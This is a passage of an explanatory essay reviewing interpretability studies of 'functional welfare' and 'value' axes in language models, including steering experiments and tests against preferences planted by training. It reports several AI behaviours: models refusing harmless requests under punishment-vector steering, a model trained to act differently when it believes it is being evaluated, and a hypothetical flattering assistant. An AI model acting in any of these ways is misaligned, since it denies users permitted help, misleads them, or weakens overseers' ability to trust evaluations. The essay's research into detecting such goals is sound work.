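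Both vectors had effects outside the maze. Steering with the punishment vector made models describe themselves more negatively, doubt their answers, refuse harmless requests and fall into loops of self-correction. Steering with the reward vector had the opposite effects. The vectors also tracked whether a model had answered math questions correctly. But the researchers took that reading just after telling the model whether it was right, so the vectors may have reflected this feedback rather than the model's own judgment.

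The axis between the two vectors seems to predate the maze training. When Han and colleagues added the vectors to models that had never been trained on the maze, including models that had only learned to predict text, steering worked in much the same way. They conclude that training connected the maze's emojis to an axis that was already there. Rewards may not be essential, since the effects largely persisted when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. These results fit Xu and colleagues' finding that many value neurons exist before reward training. People often write about how their efforts are going, so a model might learn such an axis just by predicting text.

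The researchers call it a "functional welfare axis". The conference version of the paper, *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, defines functional welfare as an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals, and does not claim that the model experiences anything.

### Is the axis a common currency?

Han and colleagues compare their axis to the common currency that Levy and Glimcher proposed for the brain. The comparison has some merit, because the same axis covers mazes, math and general knowledge.

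Williams objects that a common currency needs more than a shared scale. The brain or network must also use the scale to compare options, and Han and colleagues report no separate value for each option. At a junction in the maze, a model might have a rewarded tile to the north and a penalized one to the east. A model with a common currency would represent a high value for north and a low value for east, and would pick north because of the difference. Han and colleagues took their vectors from the end of a route, where the model had already chosen its last move. A high reading there could mean that the route turned out well, even if the model never compared north with east.

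Williams considers a possible reply, that the model may have only two options, to carry on or to try something else, and switches whenever the reading falls below some threshold. The loops of self-correction under the punishment vector fit this idea. But those loops occurred in math problems, and the maze couldn't have produced real backtracking, because tiles became penalized once the model visited them.

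The axis might instead be a signal the model learns from, like the critic's estimate in actor-critic learning. Williams finds no evidence for this either. During training, the reward changes the model's weights from outside, so it doesn't have to pass through any internal signal. A model could still use the axis to learn from feedback within a single conversation, but Han and colleagues didn't test that.

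The objection seems right, and it suggests an experiment. Researchers could steer the model up the axis while it reads about the eastern tile and down while it reads about the northern one, as Gilg and colleagues did with pairs of tasks. If the model then moved east into the penalty, the axis would be functioning as a common currency.

### The value axis

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a similar axis without training a model in any environment. They generated 300 conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and the user replies only "+1" or "−1". They took the first paragraph written after the assistant worked out the rule, averaged Qwen3-8B's activations after the dash, and subtracted the average before it. The difference should reflect the moment when success becomes likely.

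The resulting axis almost perfectly separated text before the crucial point from text after it for 25 rules the researchers had not used to build it. It also worked on material with no hidden rules. On competition math problems, readings were higher when the model went on to say that its answer was correct, and they fell just before it wrote something like "Wait". Readings were also higher for working code than for corrupted code, although the gap was small for subtle bugs.

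Steering the axis upward made the model more confident and less likely to backtrack or comment its code. Steering it downward produced long, rambling comments and more changes of direction. These effects closely resemble those of Han and colleagues' vectors, although one team used rewards in a maze and the other used invented conversations. Together, the two experiments suggest more strongly than either alone that these models have and use a general signal for whether to keep going.

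### Checking a readout against a planted preference

Researchers can only infer how much a monkey values a juice from its behavior, which is the source of Hayden and Niv's relativity problem. With a neural network, they know which reward they used in training. They can also deliberately train a preference into the network and test whether a readout detects it.

Most of these experiments don't fully use that advantage, because the researchers needed the known reward to build the readout. Xu and colleagues trained their probes on right and wrong answers, and Han and colleagues sorted routes by the reward at the end. Jiang and colleagues ran a fairer test by building their axis from the guessing game and then checking it against preferences they had planted separately.

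They trained 50 versions of the model, each to pick a particular word, such as "accordion", from a short list. The training method, direct preference optimization, makes a chosen response more likely than a rejected one and never mentions the value axis. They then compared the model's choices with the axis readings for each word on the list:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
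| The model picks the planted word | 27% | 88% |
| The planted word has the highest reading in the assistant's reply | 21% | 36% |
| The planted word has the highest reading in the user's list (ten of the models) | 19% | 20% |

Guessing among four or five words would be right 20% to 25% of the time. The training worked very well on the model's choices, but the axis reflected only a fraction of that effect. Using the axis to identify the model's favorite in a single trial would give the wrong word almost two-thirds of the time.

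Over many trials, the favorite might still stand out. But some words had high readings before any training, so a developer would need the original model for comparison. The axis does better with that comparison. In 44 of the 50 models, the planted word ranked first more often after training than before. In ordinary sentences, the reading for the planted word rose about 25 times as much as the readings for other words. A developer who checks a model before and after each round of training could therefore notice that something had become more attractive to it, but only if they thought to test for that thing.

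Steering gave a clearer negative result, since raising activations along the value axis on a word in the user's list didn't make the model pick that word more often. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects the assistant's confidence in its own course of action, not how desirable an option is.

They did find a second axis that behaves more like an option's value. They built it by contrasting the paragraph in which the assistant first satisfies the rule with the next paragraph, which the assistant writes after receiving approval. After training, the planted word scored highest on this axis more often than before, both in the user's list and in the assistant's reply. Steering a word upward along the axis raised the chance of choosing that word from 37.7% to 44.1%. The effect was much smaller than the one Gilg and colleagues achieved in Gemma. But the finding suggests that a single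 model can have one signal for how good an option is and another for how well its own work is going, and that a researcher could easily mistake one for the other.

The planted preferences also affected unrelated work. When the researchers told a model to use the word it had been trained to prefer in function and variable names, it wrote code with fewer comments, as it did when they steered the value axis upward. Models trained to avoid a word wrote more comments when they had to use it. A high reading may therefore mean only that the text contains something that training once rewarded. For example, an assistant trained on users' ratings might produce high readings whenever it writes "Great question", however good or bad the answer is.

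### Progress toward which goal

A high reading is ambiguous even without such leaks. Jiang and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to write a particular kind of code annotation only when it believes it is being evaluated. Its readings were higher for prompts it recognized as evaluations. The model may associate evaluations with reward, which would worry a developer, or evaluations may simply have clearer criteria for success, which would not.

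Low readings are also hard to interpret. In a large collection of real user requests, Qwen's readings were lowest for questions such as whether Taiwan is part of China, and highest for requests to extract a figure from a document. The version of the model trained only to predict text didn't show this pattern. Later training may have led the model to predict failure on political questions, but the readings don't show whether failure would mean being inaccurate, causing offense or breaking a developer's rule.

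Developers also can't fix a bad goal by raising the reading. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* points out that Han and colleagues' axis combines a model's ability to register that it is failing with its overreactions to failure, such as refusing harmless requests. Raising the reading may stop the overreactions by making the model register failure as success. The flattering assistant might then flatter just as much but hesitate less.

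A progress signal can still help to identify a goal if researchers watch what moves it. Suppose an assistant answers a question and then learns two things, whether its answer was correct and whether the user liked it. If the signal works as intended, it should move as follows:

| What the assistant learns | Honest assistant | Flattering assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the user liked it | Rises | Rises |
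| Correct, but the user disliked it | Rises | Falls |
| Wrong, but the user liked it | Falls | Rises |

Most ordinary conversations belong in the first row, where the two assistants look the same. The other rows distinguish them, but only if the signal doesn't respond to approval itself. Jiang and colleagues built their axis from a game in which the user's approval was the only measure of success, so readings along it might rise with approval in any assistant. Researchers would first have to try the test on two assistants, one deliberately trained to be accurate and the other to please, and confirm that their readings differ.
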